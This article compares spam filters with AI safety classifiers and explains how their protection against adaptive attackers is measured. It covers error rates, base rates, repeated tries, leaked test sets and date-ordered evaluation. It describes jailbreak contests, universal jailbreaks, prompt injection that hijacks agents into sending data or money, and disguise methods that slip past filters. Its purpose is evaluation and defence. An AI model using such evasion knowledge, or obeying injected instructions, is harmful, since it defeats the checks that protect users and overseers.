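# Measuring how well AI filters protect against adversaries who adapt

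## Spam filters, AI guardrails and what it means for them to work

A content filter is a program that scores each message, prompt or model output and blocks those that score above a threshold. Email providers have used filters for more than two decades against spam, the unsolicited bulk mail that advertisers and fraudsters send. Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, now use similar programs to check what goes into and comes out of the model. These programs, called guardrails or safety classifiers, are meant to keep users from getting help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. In both fields, the people the filter is meant to stop adapt to it. A filter's results on a fixed list of known attacks are therefore a doubtful guide to how much protection it will give a few months later, and measuring that protection requires more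 precise terms than "effective."

### From input to verdict

An email filter, the simpler case, breaks a message's text into features, mostly single words, and adds up the weights of those features to get a score. It delivers the message to the inbox if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to the spam folder or discards it. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, three spam researchers writing in *Communications of the ACM* in 2007, describe how a learning algorithm sets the weights. It takes messages that people have labelled as spam or ham (legitimate mail) and adjusts tens or even hundreds of thousands of weights until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. In logistic regression, a common method, the score is s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of that word and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1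 + e^(−s)) then turns the score into an estimated probability of spam. Because losing a job offer to the spam folder is worse than having to delete one more advertisement, providers set the threshold so that the filter stops a message only when this probability is close to 1.

*The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) dates the first case of spam to 1978, when the Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a computer to over 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It dates the first mass campaign to 1994, when a law firm posted to more than six thousand online discussion groups. Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman. Heckerman and others at Microsoft had begun work in 1997 on filters that learn from examples, and such filters kept users from seeing most of this spam. By 2019 the network company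 Cisco was advertising an appliance that it said caught over 99.9% of spam with less than one false alarm in a million. These are Cisco's own figures for its product, though Ferrara also describes the large providers' filters as close to perfect at detecting spam.

Filters can check both what goes into an AI model and what comes out. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes an input filter that either blocks the user's prompt or passes it to the model. If the prompt passes, the model writes a response, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it. If either filter blocks the exchange, the user gets a stock refusal instead. An attack that gets past the filters can still fail, because the model's own training also makes it refuse many harmful requests. Under *SoK*'s formal definition, a jailbreak succeeds only if the filter allows the exchange and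 a judge finds that the response meets the attacker's harmful goal. The survey therefore reports both the share of attacks that pass the filter and the attack success rate, which is the share that pass it and also draw a harmful response.

Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so an output filter has to judge an answer before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does this. After every token (a word or a piece of one), the filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this system with one in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. It is calculated like the spam score,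 with activations in place of words, and takes almost no compute to run on every exchange. When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. During a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

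When a filter blocks a request, the system can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Filters now also distinguish one product from another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations with a use for the full capabilities must apply for Mythos.

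### What attackers want and what they can see

Spammers want to get bulk mail into inboxes, and they can check whether it gets there. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that spammers open accounts at a large provider and may repeatedly send test messages there until they understand how to beat its filter. They send in bulk only after that, and some keep watching the test accounts during the run so that they can adjust.

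A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its maker wants it to refuse. The attacker here is the customer, who wants the content of the answer. Jailbreakers do not see the filter's score or its threshold, but they see each response, and a refusal or a notice of the switch to a weaker model shows at once that an attempt has failed. It is harder for them to tell whether an answer is correct. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model in February 2025, it supplied an automatic grader that showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic acknowledges in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that this made the contest easier than real misuse, since a real attacker could check the instructions only by trying to follow them.

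In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. The danger is greatest with agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, assume an attacker who controls what a tool returns to the agent but has no access to the model or the detector. The attacker tries to make the agent send data or money, or in some variants only to stop it from finishing its task. Such an attacker may never see a refusal, and learns of success mainly when the money or data arrives. This is poorer feedback than a jailbreaker gets, unless the attacker opens an account with the same product and tests attacks there, as spammers do.

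### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Lowering the threshold makes the filter block more items of both kinds, so the miss rate falls and the false alarm rate rises.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. It plots the catch rate, which is one minus the miss rate, on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. Random guessing produces the diagonal, and a perfect filter reaches the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect filter. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

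A company can change how strict its filter is or try to build a better filter, and Anthropic did both in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its cybersecurity filters have a "safety margin", meaning a request must look clearly safe to pass, and that Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier model. Email filters do the reverse and stop a message only if it looks clearly bad. In biology, Anthropic went further and blocked almost all queries at launch. It then rewrote the rules the biology filter learns from and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that switches to the weaker model on biology queries fell by about 85% in testing, while the new filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. That suggests the filter improved, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version,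 so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from a better filter and how much from a more lenient one.

To compare two filters fairly, testers hold one of the error rates constant. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers until each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and compared attack success rates at that setting. However, a refusal rate is only a proxy for the false alarm rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, cautions that block rates are not error rates, because measuring an error rate requires items whose correct labels are known. If a system refuses 0.05% of its traffic, wrongly blocked prompts make up at most 0.05% of that traffic, but the refusal rate gives no information about misses. User complaints have the same weakness. In Microsoft's *The nuances of measuring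 spam effectiveness*, a filter engineer recalls judging the product by how many people were reporting spam. The team's impressions were seldom wrong, but few others trusted them, so the engineer had to build a system that measured effectiveness automatically and continuously.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 99% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It therefore stops 99 attacks, but also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. About 9% of its alarms (99 of roughly 1,099) are real attacks.

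A filter's precision is the share of its alarms that are real. If π is the share of attacks in the traffic, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f). When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and raising the catch rate hardly improves precision. Stopping all 100 attacks would raise it only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 50%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued for the same reason that the false alarm rate limits the performance of programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. The ROC curve doesn't show this problem, because neither of its axes depends on how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that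 stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% when one in a thousand is, although the ROC curve is the same in both cases.

Published tests contain so many attacks that the effect is easy to overlook. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. One of the detectors they trained had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 0.80 on a test set that was half attacks. Precision also depended on the share of difficult cases among the harmless sessions, and varying only that share moved it between 0.039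 and 0.117.

The harm done by a precision of 9% depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only blocks the prompt, the filter refuses one harmless prompt in a thousand, which most users will rarely notice. An analyst who has to read every flagged conversation reads eleven to find one attack. A rule that closed accounts at the first alarm would shut out ten innocent users for each attacker, which is a reason to wait for repeated alarms. Filtering in two stages eases the problem, because attacks make up a larger share of the traffic that reaches the second stage. If the first stage passed on 5.5% of the million prompts, including all 100 attacks, the share of attacks would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 550.

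### Four meanings of "effective"

In the narrowest sense, a filter is effective if it misses few of the items it is meant to catch. In 2025, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and found that 86% of them succeeded against a model without filters and 4.4% against the same model with them. Both percentages count each prompt once, no matter who might send it or how often.

Counting people gives a different result. In Anthropic's public contest, participants tried to get a guarded model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got an answer to at least one question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on the contest. Four got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. The share of attackers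 who succeeded was therefore 2.4% if success means one answer, 0.03% if it means all eight, and about 0.007% if it means a universal jailbreak.

A successful bypass can also do very little damage. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The bypass therefore gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the US government took the report seriously enough to impose export controls, after which the company withdrew the model from all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how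 far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack and how easily others can obtain them. Such an assessment should also include the quality of the answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that break up a request and disguise the reply. On difficult science questions, one cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%.

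The widest sense of "working" also counts the filter's effect on people who meant no harm. Let H be the average harm prevented by stopping one attack, and K the average harm done by wrongly blocking one harmless prompt. Running costs aside, the filter is worth having if the number of attacks stopped times H exceeds the number of false alarms times K. In the example of the million prompts, 99H must exceed 1,000K, so H must be more than about ten times K. A filter against weapons easily meets that condition, but a filter against bad language may not. Anthropic's first prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attack by 183 people, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, but it was not practical to deploy because it refused too many harmless queries and cost too much to run. Averages can also understate the effect on some users. Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions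 at launch, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench, so users whose work resembles that test would have been affected far more often than average.

### When the attacker can try again

An attacker who keeps trying can be likely to succeed even when a filter has a low miss rate per item. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1% and 1,000 tries, that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

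| Chance per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a filter lets through a tenth as many attacks, an attacker needs ten times as many tries to have the same chance of getting one through. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much effort and money each try takes.

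Real attempts are rarely independent. Fifty rewordings of one idea are closer to one attempt than to fifty, because whatever lets the filter catch the first will probably let it catch the rest. As an extreme case, suppose that one attacker in a thousand has a method that always works and the rest have methods that never work. The miss rate over everyone's attempts is 0.1%, as before. But after 1,000 attempts each, only 0.1% of the attackers have succeeded, whereas the formula predicts 63%. Because the miss rate pooled over many attackers is the same in both cases, it can't be used to determine whether attempts are independent.

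Bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If a provider closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per try has about a 2% chance of success before the account is gone, although a new account restarts the count. Anthropic points out that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set off its filters and update the filters when it found a weakness, neither of which it did during the contest.

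Attackers can learn from a refusal which approach to drop, so p can rise from one try to the next. The contest results fit this. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, and four participants did in the last two, though a cash prize announced on the third day may also have drawn more effort. Once a method has worked, reusing it has a chance of success far above the original p until somebody repairs the filter.

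A low success rate in testing is not directly the chance that a single attempt will succeed. Attackers found one high-risk bypass in about 198,000 attempts against the two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues built. This rate compares one method, which had to work on more than five of eight questions, with individual prompts, many of which were presumably steps towards the same method. A count of one is also compatible with a true rate five times as high. Testers can avoid converting the rate into a chance per attempt by measuring how success grows with effort, as Anthropic did with an automated attacker over 400 turns.

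### Harm by volume and harm by a single success

A way past the filter is worth only as much to a spammer as the mail it lets through. Sending costs almost nothing per message, as Ferrara explains, and spam is profitable because it reaches enormous numbers of people. The harm is roughly h × N × m, where h is the small harm from one delivered message, N is the number sent and m is the miss rate. Halving the miss rate halves the harm, and a single missed message does little damage, so for ordinary spam the miss rate per message is close to the right measure.

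Some attackers who misuse AI need to succeed only once, because a single piece of working attack code or a single payment by a hijacked agent may be all they want. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, and the first success causes harm H, the expected harm is H × (1 − (1 − p)^n). Improvements that would make a spam filter much more useful can leave this expected harm almost unchanged. If p falls from 1% to 0.5%, an attacker with 1,000 tries still succeeds with a probability of 99.3%, down from 99.996%.

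The most serious misuse, though, takes more than one good answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that people without expertise who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon would need correct, detailed help with nearly all the steps of a long process, and that the help would have to be reliable because they could not check it themselves. If an attacker had to find a separate bypass for each of ten questions, with an independent 63% chance of success on each, all ten would succeed only about 1% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the attacker needs to find only one method, which then works on every question. This is why Sharma and colleagues test for universal jailbreaks above all.

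Email and AI systems both face some attacks that depend on volume and others that need only one success. Phishing uses fake emails to steal passwords, and one password can be enough. In a 2006 experiment at Indiana University that Ferrara recounts, 16% of recipients gave their credentials in response to messages from a stranger impersonating the university, and 72% did so when the message seemed to come from a friend. Distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival model, depends on volume much as spam does. Anthropic filters for distillation too, and a filter that stops most of those requests largely achieves its purpose.

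## Why results on a fixed test set go out of date

A good score on a fixed test set can become misleading in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, attackers and ordinary users change what they write, so the error rates of a filter that nobody updates rise in use, and the filter needs retraining. Second, developers keep building filters that do well on the same labelled examples until the scores no longer separate good filters from bad ones, and the test needs new examples. A company that reruns an old test on an unchanged filter will notice neither problem, because the score stays the same.

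### How quickly an unchanged spam filter gets worse

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured how spam filters age using two people's real email. They trained a logistic regression filter on single months of mail from progressively further back, and always tested it on the most recent month. Keeping the test month the same meant that errors could not rise because the test spam was harder to recognise, which could happen if they trained the filter once and tested it on each later month.

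Error was measured as the area above the ROC curve, or one minus the AUROC. In the first mailbox, which received 160,000 messages in eight months, the error was 0.02% with fresh training samples and 0.1% to 0.2% with samples six or seven months old. In the second, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 0.005% to 0.05% throughout, so the filter's performance may not have declined at all. Some of the drift was not caused by spammers. In one run, 26 of the 60 legitimate messages that the filter misclassified were newsletters from news organisations, which looked unlike the rest of the recipient's mail.

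Providers can collect fresh spam in trap accounts more easily than fresh ham, so Martins da Cruz and Cormack tried training the filter on new spam and old ham. In the first mailbox, this worked worse than training it on old samples of both. The filter caught almost all the spam but blocked a rapidly growing share of the ham. Because only the spam in the training data was recent, the filter had learned to treat recent messages as spam, and every message in the test month was recent.

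Deleting the explicit dates from the message headers did not help, because other features still indicated a message's age: daylight saving time, the names and software versions of mail servers, message IDs generated from the clock, and New Year greetings. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found these cues by training the same filter to separate new messages from old ones and looking at which features it used. Once they had removed the cues, combining new ham with old spam worked nearly as well as using new samples of both. Adding this year's jailbreaks to harmless prompts from three years ago risks the same error.

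Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, covered a much longer period. They trained four simple filters on each of five public email collections dated 2000 to 2010. Each of the 20 filters was more than 95% accurate on held-out mail from its own collection. On the other collections, the error rate of the filters they highlight reached 48.81%, and their tables include a case of 66.92%. Both figures come from filters trained on the 2010 collection and tested on the 2000 collection, so new tricks by spammers cannot be the cause. The legitimate mail in the 2000 collection came from a mailing list for linguists, and the filters classified much of it as spam.

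The source of the mail seems to have mattered more than its age. Filters trained on a 2002–2006 collection of mail from public forums misclassified 7% to 11% of a 2010 collection from similar sources. Filters trained on a 2006 collection built around the mailboxes of Enron employees misclassified 18% to 25% of the mail that a single server received in 2007.

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues also ran all 20 filters on spam that one collector had received in 2010 and in 2018. Twelve did worse on the later spam and eight did better, though all should have done worse if age were the main problem. All the filters trained on two of the collections improved, and all those trained on the other three declined. One filter trained on mail from 2007 caught 97.23% of the 2018 spam. These tests used only English messages, which made up less than a fifth of the 2018 spam, and included no legitimate mail, so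 they give no false alarm rates. The review is good evidence that filters do badly on mail from elsewhere, but it provides little evidence of how fast they age. Filters for AI models can decline too, as one frozen jailbreak detector did over ten months.

### How a test wears out

Test items leak into training data, and developers who don't search for them will rarely know. Developers train on text from the web and from other models, which can include copies, paraphrases and translations of published test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on two language models, says the developers compared their post-training data with 30 benchmarks and had a language model check the likely matches. They removed 20,671 training samples, which made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 test questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

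Developers also tune models to tests without training on them. The Nemotron developers note that benchmarks are used to help choose which saved version of a model to keep. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a filter that all miss 10% of attacks, and picks the one that does best on a test of 400 attacks. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the chosen version would on average appear to miss about 7%, although it is no better than the others.

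Reporting choices have a similar effect. Alibaba's filter Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, which treat borderline content differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest version an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven English tests of prompts. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the catch rate, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) According to a note under the table, this average uses whichever mode did better on each test. In the same table, the strict mode alone averages 86.2 and the loose mode 86.3, both slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard. Having two modes is reasonable because the tests define harmful content differently, but a customer has to choose a mode before knowing which prompts will arrive.

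Scores then get close to the maximum. In the same table, eight of ten filters score 98 or more on a test called SimpleSafetyTests, and seven score 97 or more on the prompts of HarmBench, a popular collection of harmful requests. But whether a test is out of date depends on what people use it to compare. HarmBench can still separate language models by how often they refuse. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found an average pass rate of 67% on it among 81 models, against 92% to 94% on three other sets of harmful requests.

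In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this loss, which they call saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a test by the standard error of that gap to get R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading scores become indistinguishable. On a test of 400 items with a best score of 99% and a fifth-best of 97%, the index is 0.81. Of 60 general tests of language models, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

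That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, which they made to stop very large tests from dominating. With the full 400 items, the index in the example falls from 0.81 to 0.02. Using the full n across their 60 tests hardly changed the ranking by saturation, but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same one of five bands. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated also partly follows from the formula. Keeping test items private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

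Finally, published attacks become less effective over time. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a rerun of 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, in which success rates were generally lower on newer models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.17% of about 50,000 attempts per model, while attacks that searched for new wordings succeeded in 5% to 9%.

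A low success rate for the attacks in a fixed test set may only mean that a model recognises them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 264 harmful prompts, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreak techniques. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. One explanation they consider is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Wrapping harmless questions in the same techniques would test this. If the explanation is right, an attacker using an unfamiliar technique may succeed much more often than the score suggests. In 2025, adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, including some with reported attack success rates near zero.

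### Young's test of known and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 percentage points.

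Part of the difference comes from the mix of prompts in each set. Accuracy counts both the harmful prompts that a filter blocks and the harmless ones that it allows. The public set had 500 harmless prompts and the new set had only 10, so a filter that lets nearly everything through does much better on the public set. The last two columns below show each filter's estimated catch rate on harmful prompts alone, assuming that its false alarm rate was the same on both sets.

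| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

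The gap shrinks from 26 points to about three for LlamaGuard-3-8B but remains very large for Qwen3Guard. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was consistent across the two sets, but it missed about half the harmful prompts in both and blocked about a third of the harmless ones.

Young suspects that the filters were trained on public test prompts, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Young describes the public prompts as mostly explicit, while the new ones present harmful requests as research or ordinary business, a style chosen because it was expected to work. A filter trained on none of these prompts would probably still do worse on the new ones. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a new prompt asks what protects against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless.

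A better experiment would vary novelty and style separately. Testers would write new prompts in both the explicit and disguised styles, then compare the new explicit prompts with the published ones. If a filter caught both equally often, familiarity with the published prompts could not explain its high score. To isolate the effect of leakage, *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes training two copies of the same model, one on data that includes test items and the other on the same number of samples without them. Only a developer with the original training data could do this properly for Qwen3Guard.

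Nobody appears to have repeated Young's comparison in 2026, but two studies of related filters had better controls. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless items. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates the outputs of an agent's tools. Across all fifteen detectors, the ranking on one of these tests did not predict the ranking on the other.

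Liu searched PIGuard's training data, which its developers had published, and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These included most of the text attacks in BIPIA's training half but none from its test half. Counting only test-half attacks lowered PIGuard's catch rate from 97.9% to 95.1%, so copied attacks explain little of its lead. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in the product names of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Nine is a small sample, but there is no sign that having seen the attacks helped.

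The form of the inputs seems to have mattered more. The detector with the best results on both of Liu's agent tests had been trained on text that resembled tool outputs, and a search of five of its training datasets found no attacks from any of the tests. If Young's filters behave similarly, much of Qwen3Guard's fall comes from the unfamiliar style of the new prompts. Leakage would then be a smaller part of the problem, but that would not help a customer whose attackers choose an unfamiliar style.

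In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) reached a similar result with filters that read a model's internal activations. Fomin pooled 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When the training and test items came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912, meaning a random attack scored below a random harmless prompt in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Because eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, a filter could often get the right answer by recognising the source, much as the spam filter recognised the date. Removing suspicious features worked for email, but here removing the 14 most suspicious ones changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

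A low score on a second test can also mean that the two tests measure different things. According to *GuardNet* (2026), one prompt-injection detector had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on an unseen test. However, the unseen test consisted of harmful requests with no injected instructions, and the detector was not built to find such requests.

### What a fixed test can still show

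Fixed tests are easy for anyone to run and repeat. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test for prompt-injection detectors, publishes a checksum for its files so that laboratories can confirm they used identical items. It keeps all the paraphrases and disguised versions of an example together, in either the training data or the test data. It also scores disguised attacks and unfamiliar kinds of text separately, which makes it easier to see weaknesses that a high average could obscure.

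Fixed test sets are especially good at catching regressions, where an update makes a filter worse. Suppose the old version of a filter misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and the new version misses 120. If the two versions had faced different samples of attacks, this difference of two percentage points could easily be chance (z = 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96). On a fixed test, developers can compare the versions item by item. Suppose the new version misses 30 attacks that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. McNemar's test, which Young also used, ignores the items on which the versions agree and gives (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the update has almost certainly made the filter worse on these attacks. This comparison works even on a test that is too easy to rank the leading filters. Martins da Cruz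 and Cormack relied on the same property when they kept one test month for all their runs.

False alarm rates also seem to carry over better than catch rates. In Liu's study, the detectors that wrongly flagged many harmless tool outputs on one agent test generally did so on the other. Also, people don't alter harmless traffic to defeat a filter. The test items still have to resemble the traffic the filter will screen. One detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs.

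For attacks, failing a fixed test is more informative than passing it. A filter that misses well-known jailbreaks is inadequate, because anyone can copy them, but stopping them shows only that the filter stops those attacks at the stated false alarm rate. Liu treats the study's catch rates as upper bounds on what the detectors would achieve against an attacker who adapts. A higher score also doesn't show that a new filter is better than an old one unless the test items are more recent than the training data of both. Outsiders can rarely check this, because only two of the fifteen detectors in Liu's study came with enough published training data to search.

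## Testing a filter in date order, with feedback

Testers can ensure that a filter has not trained on the test items by replaying recorded messages in the order they arrived. The filter judges each message before it gets the correct label, so it learns only from the labels of older messages. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the term "temporal bias" for training on samples newer than the test samples, and counts it as one of two biases that invalidate a large share of published detection results.

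Ten-fold cross-validation, a common laboratory method, ignores the dates of messages. The tester divides the messages at random into ten parts and tests a filter on each part after training it on the other nine. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, illustrate the drawback with a burst of five nearly identical spam messages. In use, a filter might miss the first, learn from the correction and catch the other four. After a random split, the training data almost certainly contain several of the five, so the test hardly measures how the filter handles the first message of a new kind, which matters a great deal when adversaries adapt.

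### The TREC procedure

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran a Spam Track from 2005 to 2007. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo coordinated it. According to Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, thirty-five participants entered filters over the three years, and the test collections held 721,461 messages in all. Every filter went through the same steps:

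1. Start the filter in its initial state.
2. Give it the next message in order of arrival. The filter returns a verdict (spam or ham) and a score, which is higher the more the message looks like spam.
3. Record the verdict and the score.
4. Give the filter the true label, either at once or later, and let it update itself.
5. Return to step 2 until no messages are left, then calculate the error rates from the record.

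According to Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, the track allowed filters an average of two seconds per message and no network access. Without the network, a filter gives the same results if someone repeats the test years later, but it cannot consult the shared blacklists of senders that many filters use in practice.

Step 4 requires a true label for every message, and people make mistakes when they label tens of thousands of messages. Cormack and Lynam start from the recipient's sorting and run several filters on the mail. A person then rereads every message that any filter classifies differently from its current label, and corrects the label if it is wrong. They repeat this until no more labels change.

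### The measures

TREC calls the false alarm rate hm% (ham misclassification) and the miss rate sm% (spam misclassification). It also combines the two kinds of error in summary measures. The first, (1−ROCA)%, is the area above the ROC curve as a percentage, 100 × (1 − AUROC). It does not depend on the threshold.

The logistic average misclassification percentage, lam%, uses the verdicts instead of the scores. With logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the formula is

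lam = logit⁻¹((logit(hm) + logit(sm))/2),

which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds of the two errors. Suppose a filter misjudges 0.1% of ham and 2% of spam. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 49, and their geometric mean is 1 to √(999 × 49), or about 1 to 221. As a rate, that is 1 in 222, so lam% is about 0.45%. If the filter then cut its ham errors tenfold, lam% would fall to 0.14%, while the ordinary average of the two rates would barely move, from 1.05% to 1.005%.

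The weakness of lam% is that it treats both errors as equally bad. A filter that lost 2% of ham and missed 0.1% of spam would also score 0.45%, and few people would want to use it. An extreme threshold can also produce a good lam%. On the public collection of 2005, the open-source filter Bogofilter had the best lam%, 0.30%, because it blocked only 0.01% of ham, although it missed 10.47% of spam. It came fifth by (1−ROCA)% (Cormack, 2006, *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*).

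TREC's third summary measure, the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, resembles what developers of AI filters now often report. Testers find the threshold that gives this false alarm rate after the run, when they have all the scores. A company has to choose its threshold in advance, which can lead to many more false alarms than it intended. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a jailbreak detector so that it would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which language model it was protecting. They recommend reporting the false alarm rate that a filter reaches on realistic traffic, along with its catch rate for each family of attacks.

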